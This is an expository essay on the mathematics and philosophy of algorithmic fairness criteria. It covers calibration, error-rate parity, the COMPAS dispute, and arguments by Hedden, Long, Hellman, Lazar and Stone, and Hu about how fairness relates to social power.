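# Social power and the formal fairness of predictive algorithms

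## Fairness criteria, power and the question of separating them

Algorithmic fairness is the study of when it is fair to treat people according to statistical predictions about them. Lenders predict who will repay a loan, courts predict which defendants the police will arrest again, and child-protection agencies predict which children are at risk of maltreatment. Much of the research concerns formal fairness criteria, which are mathematical conditions that compare an algorithm's predictions with later records for each group. One criterion requires that, among people with a score of 70%, the predicted outcome be observed equally often for women and men. Another requires that false alarms be equally common in both groups.

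An institution that meets such a condition can offer it as a guarantee. But the people who produce and use these predictions have authority over others. They choose what to predict, keep the records, and can refuse a loan or keep a defendant in jail. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether the guarantee can be separated from these relations of power, partly because "depends on power" has more than one meaning. The criteria are precise, and the mathematics behind them requires little more than school algebra.

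### From data to treatment

A county, for example, must decide which arrested people to release before trial. It has records of past defendants' ages, their earlier arrests, and whether the police arrested them again within two years. Rearrest in that period is the target outcome, the recorded event that the algorithm predicts. Anyone whose records show it is a "positive" and everyone else is a "negative", so a positive is an undesirable outcome here. A model learns patterns in the records that link the other facts to the target outcome. It then gives each new defendant a score, such as 0.8, that estimates the probability of rearrest. The county sets a threshold, and the system flags anyone whose score reaches it. Flagged people may be kept in jail while others go home.

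The decision-maker, the person or body that acts on the prediction, may have had no part in building the model. For example, a judge may read a score from a tool that a company designed and a sheriff's office bought.

Fairness criteria usually enter late in this process. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2020) lists the choices that the mathematics takes as given, including the policy's goal, the population subject to it and the actions open to the decision-maker. For example, a court could send defendants text reminders of their hearings or help with travel costs, but most of the technical literature reduces the options to "release" and "detain". A criterion can then show that a county distributes detention evenly, but not whether detention was an acceptable option.

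### The criteria

G stands for a person's group, S for the score and t for the threshold. Y is 1 if the records show the target outcome and 0 if they do not. The share of people with score r who have the target outcome is P(Y = 1 | S = r). A group's base rate, P(Y = 1 | G = g), is the share of the whole group for whom the records show the target outcome.

The definitions below largely follow Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*.

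- Calibration within groups: in every group compared, a share r of the people with score r have the target outcome. Formally, P(Y = 1 | S = r, G = g) = r for every score r and every group g.
- Predictive parity: among flagged people, the share who have the target outcome is the same in each group. Formally, P(Y = 1 | S ≥ t, G = g) is equal across groups. Statisticians know this share as the positive predictive value, or PPV.
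- Equalised odds: both error rates are the same in each group. The false positive rate is the share of negatives whom the system flags, P(S ≥ t | Y = 0, G = g). The false negative rate is the share of positives whom it does not flag, P(S < t | Y = 1, G = g).
- Statistical parity: the system flags the same share of each group, so P(S ≥ t | G = g) is equal across groups.

The order of the terms around the vertical bar in a conditional probability determines what a fairness criterion measures. Calibration and predictive parity condition on the prediction and measure the outcome, which suits a judge who has a score in hand. Equalised odds conditions on the outcome and measures the prediction, which suits a defendant who did not reoffend and wants to know how likely people like her were to be jailed anyway. The false positive rate therefore divides by all the negatives in a group; dividing by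 all the flagged people would give a different quantity. Statistical parity ignores the target outcome. It suits hiring or admissions, where the law may call for equal proportions, but Chouldechova finds it hard to motivate for predictions of reoffending.

Calibration does not guarantee predictive parity. Suppose an algorithm flags everyone who scores 0.6 or higher, and the flagged members of one group mostly score 0.9 while those of the other mostly score 0.6. Even if the scores are calibrated in both groups, flagged people in the first group will have the target outcome more often.

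### A worked example

Suppose a system gives each person in two groups of 1,000 people each a calibrated score of either 0.8 or 0.2. In group A, 500 people score 0.8 and 500 score 0.2. In group B, 200 score 0.8 and 800 score 0.2. The system flags everyone who scores 0.8.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Positives among people scoring 0.8 | 400 of 500 | 160 of 200 |
| Positives among people scoring 0.2 | 100 of 500 | 160 of 800 |
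| Base rate | 50% | 32% |
| Share of the group flagged | 50% | 20% |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 680 (5.9%) |
| False negative rate | 100 of 500 (20%) | 160 of 320 (50%) |

Calibration holds, and because only one score lies above the threshold, predictive parity does too. Equalised odds fails. A negative in group A is more than three times as likely to be detained as a negative in group B, while half of group B's positives go free. These differences arise without any miscalculation. Out of every 100 people who score 0.8, 20 are negatives, and group A has many more people at that score and fewer negatives overall, so a larger share of its negatives are detained.

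The county could equalize the error rates by randomly choosing 162 of group A's 500 high scorers to leave unflagged and 65 of group B's 800 low scorers to flag. Both groups would then have a false positive rate of about 13.5% and a false negative rate of about 46%. But predictive parity would no longer hold, because a flag would still mean an 80% chance of rearrest in group A but about 65% in group B. The county would also be jailing 65 people whom its own model rates as low risk, and a defence lawyer would object to that.

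### Why the criteria conflict

Better engineering does not remove the conflict. Chouldechova derived an identity that shows why, using only counts of people. The derivation starts with a group of N people with base rate p, false positive rate FPR and false negative rate FNR.

The group contains pN positives. The system flags a share (1 − FNR) of them, so the number of correctly flagged people is pN(1 − FNR). These make up a share PPV of everyone flagged. For each correctly flagged person there are therefore (1 − PPV)/PPV wrongly flagged ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the number of negatives, (1 − p)N, gives the false positive rate:

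FPR = (p / (1 − p)) × ((1 − PPV) / PPV) × (1 − FNR)

For group A the right-hand side is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%. For group B it is 0.47 × 0.25 × 0.5, or 5.9%. If two groups have the same PPV and the same false negative rate but different base rates, only the first factor on the right differs, so their false positive rates must differ. The only exceptions are systems that never flag a negative or never flag a positive. In practice, a designer facing unequal base rates has to let at least one of the three quantities differ between the groups.

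In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a companion result that needs no threshold. They required calibration within groups, the same average score for negatives in each group, and the same average score for positives in each group. The last two conditions extend the idea of equal error rates from yes-or-no flags to graded scores. A scoring method can meet all three conditions only if the data allow perfect prediction or the groups have equal base rates.

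The proof is short. Let x be the average score of a group's negatives and y the average score of its positives. Calibration makes the average score of the whole group equal its base rate, because a share r of the people at each score r are positives. Hence

(1 − p)x + py = p

Balance requires the same x and y in both groups. If the base rates differ, the equation gives each group a different line, and the lines cross only at x = 0 and y = 1. At that point prediction is perfect, since every negative scores 0 and every positive scores 1. Balance fails in the worked example because the negatives average 0.32 in group A and 0.24 in group B, and the positives average 0.68 and 0.50.

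When groups have equal base rates, an algorithm can meet all three conditions, for instance by giving every person the same score, but a particular algorithm may still fail to. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that any method that approximately meets all three conditions must be close to one of the two special cases. Their theorem covers any way of arriving at scores, including a panel of experienced judges. Calibration also conflicts with a version of statistical parity that requires equal average scores across groups. If scores are calibrated, each group's average score equals its base rate, so the averages differ whenever the base rates do.

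Later work has qualified the result slightly. Benger and Ligett, in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, measured how far a predictor departs from calibration and from equalised odds. When group membership adds no information about the outcome beyond what the data already show, the best achievable combinations of the two departures form a continuous convex curve. A small relaxation of calibration can then produce a relatively large gain in the equality of errors. When the data omit group membership but it still carries information about the outcome, there may be no predictor that is fully calibrated in each group.

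They also found an exception for outcomes with more than two values. For example, each person might toss three coins that are fair in one group and land heads a quarter of the time in the other, with the exact sequence as the target. An algorithm that reports only the number of heads satisfies the general forms of both criteria. Its predictions are imperfect, since one head leaves three possible sequences, but these are equally likely in either group. Rearrest and default are yes-or-no outcomes, so the exception does not apply to the cases that people argue about.

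### The COMPAS dispute

Researchers in educational testing had studied fair prediction since the 1960s, but the current debate began in 2016 with a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial risk score that the company Northpointe sold to American courts and corrections agencies. The score draws on a defendant's answers to a questionnaire and does not use race. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters at ProPublica, an American news organisation, tested it. They obtained the scores of people whom Broward County, Florida, had assessed in 2013 and 2014, mostly to decide on release before trial, and matched them with court and jail records. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending and treated a score of 5 or above, on COMPAS's scale of 1 to 10, as a flag.

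Among black defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had flagged 805 of 1,795 (45%), compared with 349 of 1,488 (23%) among white defendants with no new arrest. Among defendants who were rearrested, 28% of black defendants had received low scores, compared with 48% of white defendants. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against black defendants. Northpointe replied that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity, and the same counts roughly support this, with positive predictive values of 63% for black defendants and 59% for white defendants. Other researchers found that defendants with the same score had a similar likelihood of rearrest in both groups. This property is slightly weaker than calibration within groups, because a score of 7 out of 10 is a rank, not a 70% probability.

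Both sides' figures were correct. Chouldechova reported base rates of 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, and with base rates that far apart, the identity rules out equal error rates at any threshold where predictive parity holds. She found that the imbalance persisted at a cut-off of 7, higher than the threshold some critics had called too low. Differences in criminal history do not fully explain the imbalance. Among defendants with no new arrest, the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants, and 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge. Equalising the false positive rates while holding the predictive value at the white defendants' level would have meant failing to flag about 70% of the black defendants who were rearrested.

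*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identified an error in how the reporters had assembled their two-year sample. The error inflated the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1% and distorted the predictive values. It had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so the asymmetry that started the argument remains after the correction.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, the quarrel led many scholars to assume that some mathematical formula must be important to judging whether an algorithm is fair, even though they disagreed about which one. The same entry reports that Ben Green and Lily Hu object to describing a clash of statistics as an impossibility of fairness, which they call "mistaking the map for the territory". The theorems establish which numbers can be equal at the same time, but it takes a further argument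 to show that fairness requires a given equality.

### Three senses of power

Critics who link algorithmic fairness to power often make different claims, and an argument that works for one claim may fail for another.

Power over design is the ability to decide what an algorithm predicts, for what objective, with which data and for which groups. *The Fairness Field Guide* describes a widely used American health tool that predicted the cost of patients' care as a stand-in for how sick they were. Black patients face more barriers to care and so tend to cost less, and the tool selected too few of them for extra help. Whoever chose cost as the target exercised this kind of power, quite possibly without noticing. The power is often divided among several parties. In Broward County, a company designed the score, the police made the arrests that counted as outcomes, and the sheriff's office assigned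 each defendant to a race.

Judges, lenders and welfare officers hold a different kind of power, the power to affect people's outcomes by acting on a score. A result from Chouldechova shows how this power combines with differences in error rates. Suppose a rule gives flagged people the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. The gap between two groups in the average penalty that negatives receive is then the difference in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the two penalties. In the worked example, if a flag adds twelve months, negatives in group A serve on average 1.7 months more than negatives in group B. If a flag adds a week, the gap is about one day. The algorithm and the threshold are the same in both cases, and a legislature or a court decides how much time a flag adds.

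Political philosophers say that people are dominated when they are exposed to another's power to interfere in their choices without effective checks on its use, even if the interference never happens. A defendant whom a kind judge always releases is still dominated if no appeal, hearing or duty to give reasons would stop the judge from detaining the defendant. A severe judge who is subject to effective checks of this kind may dominate defendants less, even while affecting their outcomes far more.

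### Three questions about separation

The question "Can fairness criteria be separated from power?" combines three questions with different kinds of answer, as a comparison with voting shows. The definition of a unanimous vote does not refer to anyone's power. But whether a particular vote was unanimous may depend on who had the power to exclude dissenters from the room, and whether the unanimity is worth anything depends on whether those present were free to object.

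The criterion can be defined without mentioning power. The formulas contain a group, an outcome and a score, and the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues assumes nothing about the process that produced the data. But the formulas leave the group G and the outcome Y unspecified, so anyone applying them must first choose which groups to compare and which recorded event to count. One can reasonably ask whether they can give good reasons for those choices without discussing who holds power over whom.

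Whether the criterion is met may depend on power. This is a factual question, and the answer may vary from one institution to the next. Suppose that, in the earlier example, the police begin to patrol group B's neighbourhoods more heavily. They record 60 more rearrests among the 800 people who score 0.2, though neither the algorithm nor anyone's conduct has changed. The share of positives at that score rises from 20% to 27.5%, so calibration fails, and the false negative rate rises from 50% to 58%.

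The claim that a fairness criterion's moral importance depends on power has a modest version and a stronger one. The modest version is hard to deny: unequal error rates matter less in a system that recommends films than in one that sends people to jail, because the second system's decisions can do more harm to the people it misjudges. The stronger version holds that even a criterion an institution meets perfectly has little moral worth if the people being scored remain dominated or the surrounding institutions are unjust. Defenders of formal criteria can accept the modest version and reject the stronger one, on the ground that predicting less fairly for one group than for another is a separate wrong, regardless of who holds power.

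## The case for judging predictions apart from their social setting

If unfair prediction is a wrong in its own right, we should be able to find it, or confirm its absence, in a case where nobody holds power over anybody. The philosopher Brian Hedden built such a case in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). He lists eleven statistical criteria that researchers have proposed as conditions of fair prediction, and argues that a perfectly fair predictor can violate ten of them at the same time. This leaves only calibration within groups as a possible condition of fairness.

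A predictor is unfair in Hedden's sense if it is unfair to a person because of their membership in a group, so that the membership causes or explains the treatment. An interviewer who marks an applicant down for poor eye contact may well be unfair, but not in this sense if eye contact has nothing to do with the applicant's group. Hedden also distinguishes predictions from decisions. A fair predictor remains fair even if someone uses it for a bad purpose or only to satisfy curiosity.

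### People, coins and rooms

Each person in a population receives a random coin and is randomly assigned to room A or room B. The coins have different biases, and each is labeled with its chance of landing heads. The task is to predict whose coin will land heads. Hedden's predictor uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads for anyone with a score above 0.5.

It is hard to see how this predictor could be unfair to anyone because of their room. Its predictions do not depend on the room, the label is plainly the right evidence, and a person's room does not affect which coin they hold. No other method could be expected to predict as well.

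Hedden then puts 20 people in each room. In room A, 12 people hold coins labelled 0.75 and 8 hold coins labelled 0.125. In room B, 10 hold coins labelled 0.6 and 10 hold coins labelled 0.4. For simplicity, the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply, so each room has 10 positives (people whose coins land heads) and 10 negatives.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 10 of 20 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
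| Share of the room flagged | 12 of 20 (60%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Positive predictive value | 9 of 12 (75%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 (30%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| False negative rate | 1 of 10 (10%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Share of predictions that are wrong | 4 of 20 (20%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Average score of positives | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of negatives | 0.31 | 0.48 |

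Calibration holds, because the people at each score get heads at exactly that rate. Equalised odds, predictive parity and statistical parity all fail even though the base rates are equal, and so do the two conditions on average scores in the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues. Giving everyone a score of 0.5 would meet that theorem's conditions, but only by ignoring the labels.

The claim that fairness requires equal error rates applies to every fair predictor, so a single fair predictor with unequal error rates refutes it. The same table counts against treating predictive parity, the property Northpointe cited in defence of COMPAS, as a requirement of fairness. Hedden also concludes that if the coin predictor is perfectly fair, unequal error rates are not even a minor unfairness outweighed by some other merit.

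Hedden gives three replies to the objection that nothing in the example can be unfair because nothing happens to anyone. First, anyone who raises it concedes his point about the predictor. If error rates matter only once somebody acts on the predictions, it would be more natural to say that the action, not the predictor, can be unfair. Second, he doubts that beliefs can be objectionable only once someone acts on them. When a person infers from base rates that a black man at a club is staff and not a guest, the belief already seems objectionable. Third, one could attach prizes and penalties to the scores without making anyone's room a reason for how they are treated.

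The argument also holds without coins. Suppose an algorithm predicts loan default with perfect calibration, and the borrowers' incomes and credit histories are the result of a thoroughly unjust process. If the borrowers are randomly assigned to two rooms, the error rates may well differ between the rooms, but the algorithm does not treat anyone unfairly for being in room B.

Hedden argues for calibration on the ground that, without it, the same score would be different evidence about a person depending on their group, which seems to amount to treating people differently because of the group. He suspects that calibration is not sufficient for fairness, and he notes that requiring it can conflict with the rule that a predictor must be blind to group membership. If the coins had no labels, but everyone knew that room A's coins all had a bias of 0.1 and room B's a bias of 0.3, the only calibrated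 predictor would be one that used people's rooms. Hedden would then be inclined to keep calibration and give up the blindness rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lily Hu disputes the premise that a calibrated score means the same thing for everyone, since each person belongs to many groups at once.

### Clear cases and close calls

The error rates differ because the people in room A are mostly clear cases and the people in room B are all close calls. If room B's coins were labelled 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 0.6 and 0.4, its base rate would still be 50% and the predictor would follow the same rule, but both of its error rates would fall from 40% to 10%. Error rates thus depend both on how risk is spread within a group and on how the predictor treats the group's members.

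This is the problem of inframarginality, which Hedden traces to Ian Ayres's 2002 work on racial disparities in policing. Marginal people are those close to the threshold, and a uniform rule treats them alike whatever their group, but error rates also count everyone further away. On this view, a fair comparison is between borderline cases, so the test is whether the least suspicious black person the system flags is as suspicious as the least suspicious white person it flags. The answer is obvious for labelled coins, but Hedden acknowledges that for people it will always be controversial who counts as borderline, because that depends on which of their features ought to count.

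### Long and the misgraded student

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, reaches a similar conclusion by considering what a wrongly flagged person could complain about. A teacher marks papers from two discussion sections. Every paper deserves either an A or a B, and in both sections 80% of the teacher's Bs are correct. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A, and the teacher gives 10 Bs, 2 of them wrongly. Section 2 has 10 papers that deserve an A, and the teacher gives 20 Bs, 4 of them wrongly. If a B counts as a flag, the false positive rate is 10% in Section 1 and 40% in Section 2.

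Filbert, a student in Section 2, wrote an A paper and got a B. He complains that the procedure is unfair to his section, since it made him four times as likely to receive the wrong grade. Long grants that Filbert can complain about the mistake, but not that the procedure was unfair to his section. Had he handed in the same paper in Section 1, the teacher would have given it the same grade, with the same 20% chance that the B was wrong. So Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in Section 1. Long argues more generally that if an inequality gives the members of a group no reason to prefer to belong to another group, they cannot complain of procedural unfairness because of it, and that if nobody has such a complaint, the inequality is not enough to make the procedure unfair.

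In a variant, the teacher marks Section 1 more harshly and gives 12 Bs there, 3 of them wrongly. The false positive rate in Section 1 is now 15%, still far below Section 2's 40%. But a B in Section 1 has a 25% chance of being wrong, so Filbert should be glad to be in Section 2, even though its false positive rate is higher.

Long thinks the appeal of equal false positive rates comes from a different kind of case. Suppose 150 people are all known to be short enough for a caving trip, but 30 have to stay behind. A fair lottery gives each person a one-in-five chance of exclusion, so qualified men and women are excluded at equal rates. A court cannot hold such a lottery because it does not know which defendants would not be rearrested. If base rates differ and the score is calibrated, the court can equalise false positive rates only by setting different thresholds for people it believes are equally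 risky. Long also imagines a programme that gives cash to people at high risk of rearrest. Equalising false positive rates would then mean a higher threshold for black defendants, and fewer of them would get the money.

Long instead locates fairness in the threshold for detention. If jailing someone who would not have been rearrested is four times as bad as releasing someone who would, a court that minimises expected harm should detain only people whose risk exceeds 80%, the point at which 4 × (1 − p) equals p. Calibration matters because a miscalibrated score changes this threshold without making the change visible. If a score of 8 means an 80% risk for white defendants and 60% for black defendants, a judge who detains everyone with an 8 applies a harsher standard to black defendants. Thresholds may also differ openly when errors harm one group more, and Long finds many reasons to believe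 that pretrial detention is worse for black defendants and their communities. False positive rates can also affect the threshold indirectly, because needless detentions may do more damage in a community that already suffers many of them.

Long's argument is persuasive about Filbert, but it assumes that Filbert would have written the same paper in either section. A teacher who applies one standard to every paper can misgrade 40% of the A papers in Section 2 and 10% in the other section only if Section 2's A papers look more like B papers. That difference is bad luck when the groups are discussion sections, but it may not be when they are racial groups. A black defendant who would not have been rearrested might well have had a shorter arrest record if he had been white, because the police would have stopped him less often. If so, he has a reason to wish that he had belonged to the other group.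 His complaint is still that his group membership has made him look riskier than he is, and the unequal error rate is only a sign of that.

### Error rates as evidence

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosopher Grant, who defends equalised odds, complains of "evidentiary unfairness". Disadvantaged people often have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes. For example, living in a poor neighbourhood predicts failure to repay loans, so a poor person who would repay has trouble showing it. If Grant is right, a bank could use its best evidence in the same way for everyone, and reliable poor applicants would still have a grievance that reliable rich applicants lack.

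The legal scholar Deborah Hellman makes a more limited claim for error rates and is more critical of calibration. *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman 2020) argues that measures such as predictive parity bear on what to believe about a person, whereas fairness usually concerns how to act. Her example is a test given to 100 Greens and 100 Blues. It produces 20 false positives and 6 false negatives among the Greens, and 5 false positives and 22 false negatives among the Blues. A positive result is about equally reliable for both groups, correct 75% of the time for Greens and 76% for Blues. But most of the errors about Greens are false positives, while most of those about Blues are false negatives. If a positive result meant a refusal of parole, most errors about Greens would keep them in prison and most errors about Blues would let them out.

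This difference in error ratios looks as though somebody cares less about locking up Greens by mistake. Hellman treats it only as a reason for suspicion, and the example of groups A and B in the previous section shows why. The county applied one threshold to everyone, so it weighed the two kinds of error the same way for both groups, yet false negatives equalled false positives in group A and outnumbered them four to one in group B. The ratio varies with the base rate, so it cannot show by itself how anyone weighed the errors, but it can prompt an investigation into whether the data are biased or the algorithm compounds an earlier injustice. Hellman's preferred remedy is to make the algorithm more accurate, even if designers have to use race to do so. If unstable housing predicted reoffending among white people but not among black people, a model that used race could count unstable housing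 only for white people.

Much of this is compatible with the coin case. Hedden allows that unequal error rates may be evidence that something is wrong, and Fleisher, in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, attributes the main problems with such criteria to treating them as necessary or sufficient conditions for fairness. Hellman and Hedden's real disagreement is about calibration. Hedden thinks a belief can be unfair before anyone acts on it, so a criterion about evidence can be a criterion of fairness. Hellman thinks such a criterion is the wrong kind of thing to measure fair treatment.

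### Whether hiring has to be calibrated

The political theorist Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen criticizes calibration in another way, by asking whether anyone expects it of human decision-makers. In an example from Lippert-Rasmussen's *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, 500 men and 500 women apply for a position. Past sexism has kept women from gaining the required experience, so 180 of the men are qualified but only 20 of the women are. A hiring committee judges applicants of either sex correctly 90% of the time. It approves 194 men, of whom 162 are qualified, and 66 women, of whom 18 are qualified.

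Both error rates are 10% for men and for women. An audit study, in which researchers send employers identical applications under male and female names, would find no bias. Yet an approved man has an 84% chance of being qualified, and an approved woman has a 27% chance. Few people would conclude that the committee had been unfair to men. Even if the committee gave every man five extra points, a strict believer in calibration would have to say it was unfair to men as long as an approved man remained more likely to be qualified than an approved woman.

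Lippert-Rasmussen argues that if a lack of calibration is not unfair in hiring, it is not unfair in sentencing either, because he finds no convincing relevant difference between the two. He rules out the use of an algorithm as the difference because a computer and a committee might reach the same verdict on every applicant. Nor does he think it matters that courts belong to the state, which may share the blame for unequal base rates. He conjectures that people who care about calibration in sentencing would care just as much if the offenders had recently immigrated and the injustice that shaped them had happened abroad. He also turns Long's argument around. An unqualified man whom the committee rejected would have had the same 10% chance of being approved by luck had he been a woman, so the difference in what approval means gives him no grounds for complaint.

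The example is less damaging to Hedden than it first appears, because the men and women differ in the positive predictive value of a yes-or-no verdict, and Hedden had already rejected predictive parity as a requirement. The example bears on the criterion he does defend only if "qualified" is treated as a score. Overall, 180 of the 260 approved applicants are qualified, so a manager who read each approval as a 69% chance would underrate the men and overrate the women. It is much less clear whether that would be unfair to the men than whether the committee was unfair. Lippert-Rasmussen is also cautious about the alternative. His later article, *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), leaves open the possibility that neither calibration nor equal error rates define fairness.

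### Predictive justice

Hedden accepts that the use of a fair algorithm can have unjust results, but he argues that the fault may lie in background conditions or in the decisions people base on the algorithm, and that the best remedy may lie there too. He compares congestion charges, which reduce traffic but cost poor drivers a larger share of their income. He argues that a government could exempt poor drivers but would do better to keep the charge and cut their income tax. Hedden accepts that there can be good reason to modify or abandon even a fair algorithm when no such remedy is available, either because reform is politically impossible or because the designer is a private company that does not control how its customers use the tool.

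Lazar and Stone (2023), in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, take a position between those they call minimalists and maximalists. Minimalists want engineers to attend to how well a model performs and leave its social harms to policy-makers. Maximalists want everyone to forget abstract criteria for just algorithms and build just societies instead. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, comes close to the maximalist view when he calls the link between an algorithm's statistical properties and people's real outcomes "nebulous" at best. Lazar and Stone reject the minimalist view because they hold that moral norms apply to predictions as well as to decisions. They also hold, contrary to the maximalists, that these norms are distinct from the norms for a just society and that the engineers who build models should attend to them.

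Under their principle, a model is predictively just only if nobody could make it work better for systematically disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate loss of performance for systematically advantaged ones. Suppose that software that monitors online exams for cheating wrongly accuses 12% of honest students with dark skin and 4% of honest students with light skin, and that better training images would change these figures to 6% and 5%. The existing model violates the principle because it could work much better for dark-skinned students while working only slightly worse for light-skinned ones. The improved model may satisfy the principle even though its error rates are still unequal. Raising the error rate for light-skinned students to 12% would satisfy equalised odds but help nobody.

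Lazar and Stone argue that exam software's worse performance on darker skin is wrong even if no teacher ever acts on an accusation. They start from the factual claim that societies' ways of gathering and representing information, from the census to medical research, work better for people who are already better off. Designers treat the advantaged as the normal case and optimise for them. Cameras, for example, are designed with lighter skin as the norm, which is part of the reason exam software performs worse on darker skin. These failures result from injustice and help sustain it. A developer who prioritises a model's performance for disadvantaged groups helps repair a past wrong and refuses to take part in the habits of thought that keep it going.

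The wrong of endorsing a predictively unjust model comes in degrees. It is greater when more of the model's underperformance is avoidable. It is also greater when the cause is itself objectionable, as when a model is trained on records from an unjust past, than when the cause is an innocent statistical artefact such as inframarginality. Finally, acquiescing in injustice matters more when the agent has more power. Other things being equal, it is therefore worse for a state to endorse such a model than for an individual to do so, and worse for a large technology company than for a small contractor.

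This last step can be read in two ways. A government's endorsement may be worse because it does more to spread and entrench the habits in question, in which case the wrong still depends on effects, though not on the effects of particular decisions. Or it may be worse because a government is more able to insist on something better and so has less excuse for tolerating the defect. The second reading fits better with the claim, in the abstract of Lazar and Stone's paper, that a model can deserve moral criticism independently of its downstream effects. On either reading, one organisation may commit a more serious wrong than another even if they adopt identical models with identical error rates.

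Lazar and Stone still want to assess predictions separately from decisions. A bank that refuses a loan wants to cite the prediction as its justification, and that justification would be circular if the prediction's merits depended on the decisions it led to. They also worry that engineers will bypass the democratic process by adjusting models to produce what they consider a just society. They recommend testing a model's performance over a range of reasonable thresholds and leaving the choice of threshold to people with the authority to make it. This would hold engineers accountable for how they use their power over design without giving them the decision-maker's power.

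### What a case without history can establish

Lazar and Stone do not dispute Hedden's verdict on the coins. Under their principle, the case involves no predictive injustice either, because the gap between the rooms has an entirely innocent explanation, there is no background injustice, and nothing is at stake. They object to applying the lesson of this stripped-down case to courts and banks, because such an abstract example may leave out the features that produce injustice. They argue that we cannot assume each consideration keeps the same moral weight when the others are put back.

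Hedden can answer that his example didn't need to be realistic, because one counterexample is enough to show that certain criteria are not necessary for fairness. He is right, but this shows only that fairness does not require those criteria in every possible case. It may still require them in some. The coin example refutes the claim that fairness always requires equal error rates, but not the claim that a state has to reduce avoidable errors about people it has long mistreated.

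The missing features can be put back one at a time to see what each contributes. Lazar and Stone suggest adding benefits and burdens, then repeating the game under the same conditions. If everyone kept their coins for ten rounds, the average person in room A would be misjudged twice and the average person in room B four times. With a penalty for each mistake, room B would end up distinctly worse off. Lazar and Stone think this begins to look unfair. The intuition is not decisive, since Hedden could reply that the people in room B were unlucky to get coins that are hard to predict. But the result is perhaps harder to excuse if the organisers could easily assign the coins at random again and choose not to.

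*Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) uses imaginary worlds for a different purpose, to test whether a piece of evidence would still be informative in worlds similar to ours but without the actual injustice. The paper argues that evidence from a predictive policing algorithm fails this test while evidence from a camera-based system passes, and that using evidence that fails is more troubling when the purpose is to punish. The test would not detect anything in the coin case, because there is no injustice to remove.

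The coins themselves can also have a history. Suppose the mint examined each of room A's coins carefully but labelled room B's in batches, because it had never made much effort for the people there. Of the ten coins labelled 0.6, five really have a bias of 0.9 and five a bias of 0.3. Of the ten labelled 0.4, five have a bias of 0.7 and five a bias of 0.1. The batch labels are correct on average, so the predictor is still calibrated, and it still treats every label the same way. With accurate labels, it would make an average of 4 mistakes in room B, the same as in room A, instead of 8.

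Long could object to this predictor, because he accepts that a calibrated procedure may expose people to more risk of error than necessary. Hedden might object too. People in room B receive worse predictions because of how the mint treats their room, and his causal account of unfairness is broad enough to cover that. But the expected figures for these rooms are the same as those in Hedden's original table, so no criterion that compares only scores, outcomes and groups can distinguish the room with unpredictable coins from the room with neglected ones. Telling them apart requires knowing who could have examined the coins and why they did not.

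## What calibration says about a person, and who chooses the groups

In the last version of the coin example, room B's labels were calibrated, but none gave the true bias of its coin. This casts doubt on the usual explanation of why calibration within groups matters, which is that calibrated scores "mean the same thing" whatever group a person belongs to. In *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024), the philosopher Lily Hu finds versions of this explanation among both defenders and critics of calibration, including Hedden, Long and Hellman, and argues that it is mistaken. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives a formal version of the explanation, in which perfect calibration for each group means that group membership adds no information about the expected outcome once a person's score is known.

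On this account, a judge can take every score at face value and compare any two defendants by their scores. The judge doesn't need to know how risk varies within each group, or how the groups came to have different base rates. Calibration therefore looks like something an institution could certify without examining the social context.

*Calibration resolves epistemic uncertainty* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, points out that a decision-maker who acts only on calibrated scores cannot do better than to treat them as the true probabilities. But decision-makers usually know more about a person than their score.

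### Calibrated by race and by sex

Suppose a hospital predicts which patients will have to return within 12 weeks and sends a nurse to the home of anyone who scores at least 0.5. Its model gives 400 patients a score of 0.4. The table shows how many of them return.

| | Women | Men | Women and men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| White patients | 20 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 80 of 200 (40%) |
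| All patients | 80 of 200 (40%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 160 of 400 (40%) |

The score is calibrated by race and by sex, so an audit that checked each separately would find nothing wrong. Learning only that a patient is black, or only that the patient is a woman, gives the hospital no reason to change its estimate of 40%, but learning both raises it to 60%. None of the 400 patients gets a nurse, although the black women and the white men exceed the hospital's own risk threshold.

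Hu uses a larger example, in which everyone scores 8 out of 10. The scores are calibrated by race, by age and by combinations of the two, but not by sex, since 92.5% of the men and 67.5% of the women have the target outcome. Emily is white, female and 20 years old. Given her score of 8, we would estimate her probability of having the outcome at 80% if we think of her as a white person or as a 20-year-old, 67.5% if we think of her as a woman, and 70% if we use all three facts. Calibration by race gives us no reason to prefer the 80% estimate.

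Hu argues that real people belong to many groups at once, and that calibration in one grouping implies nothing about calibration in another. We can therefore base our beliefs about Emily on a calibrated score only if somebody has checked calibration in the right group for her. To compare everyone's scores, we would need the right group for every person, which probably differs from person to person. People who say that calibrated scores mean the same thing assume, without arguing for it, that they have the right groups.

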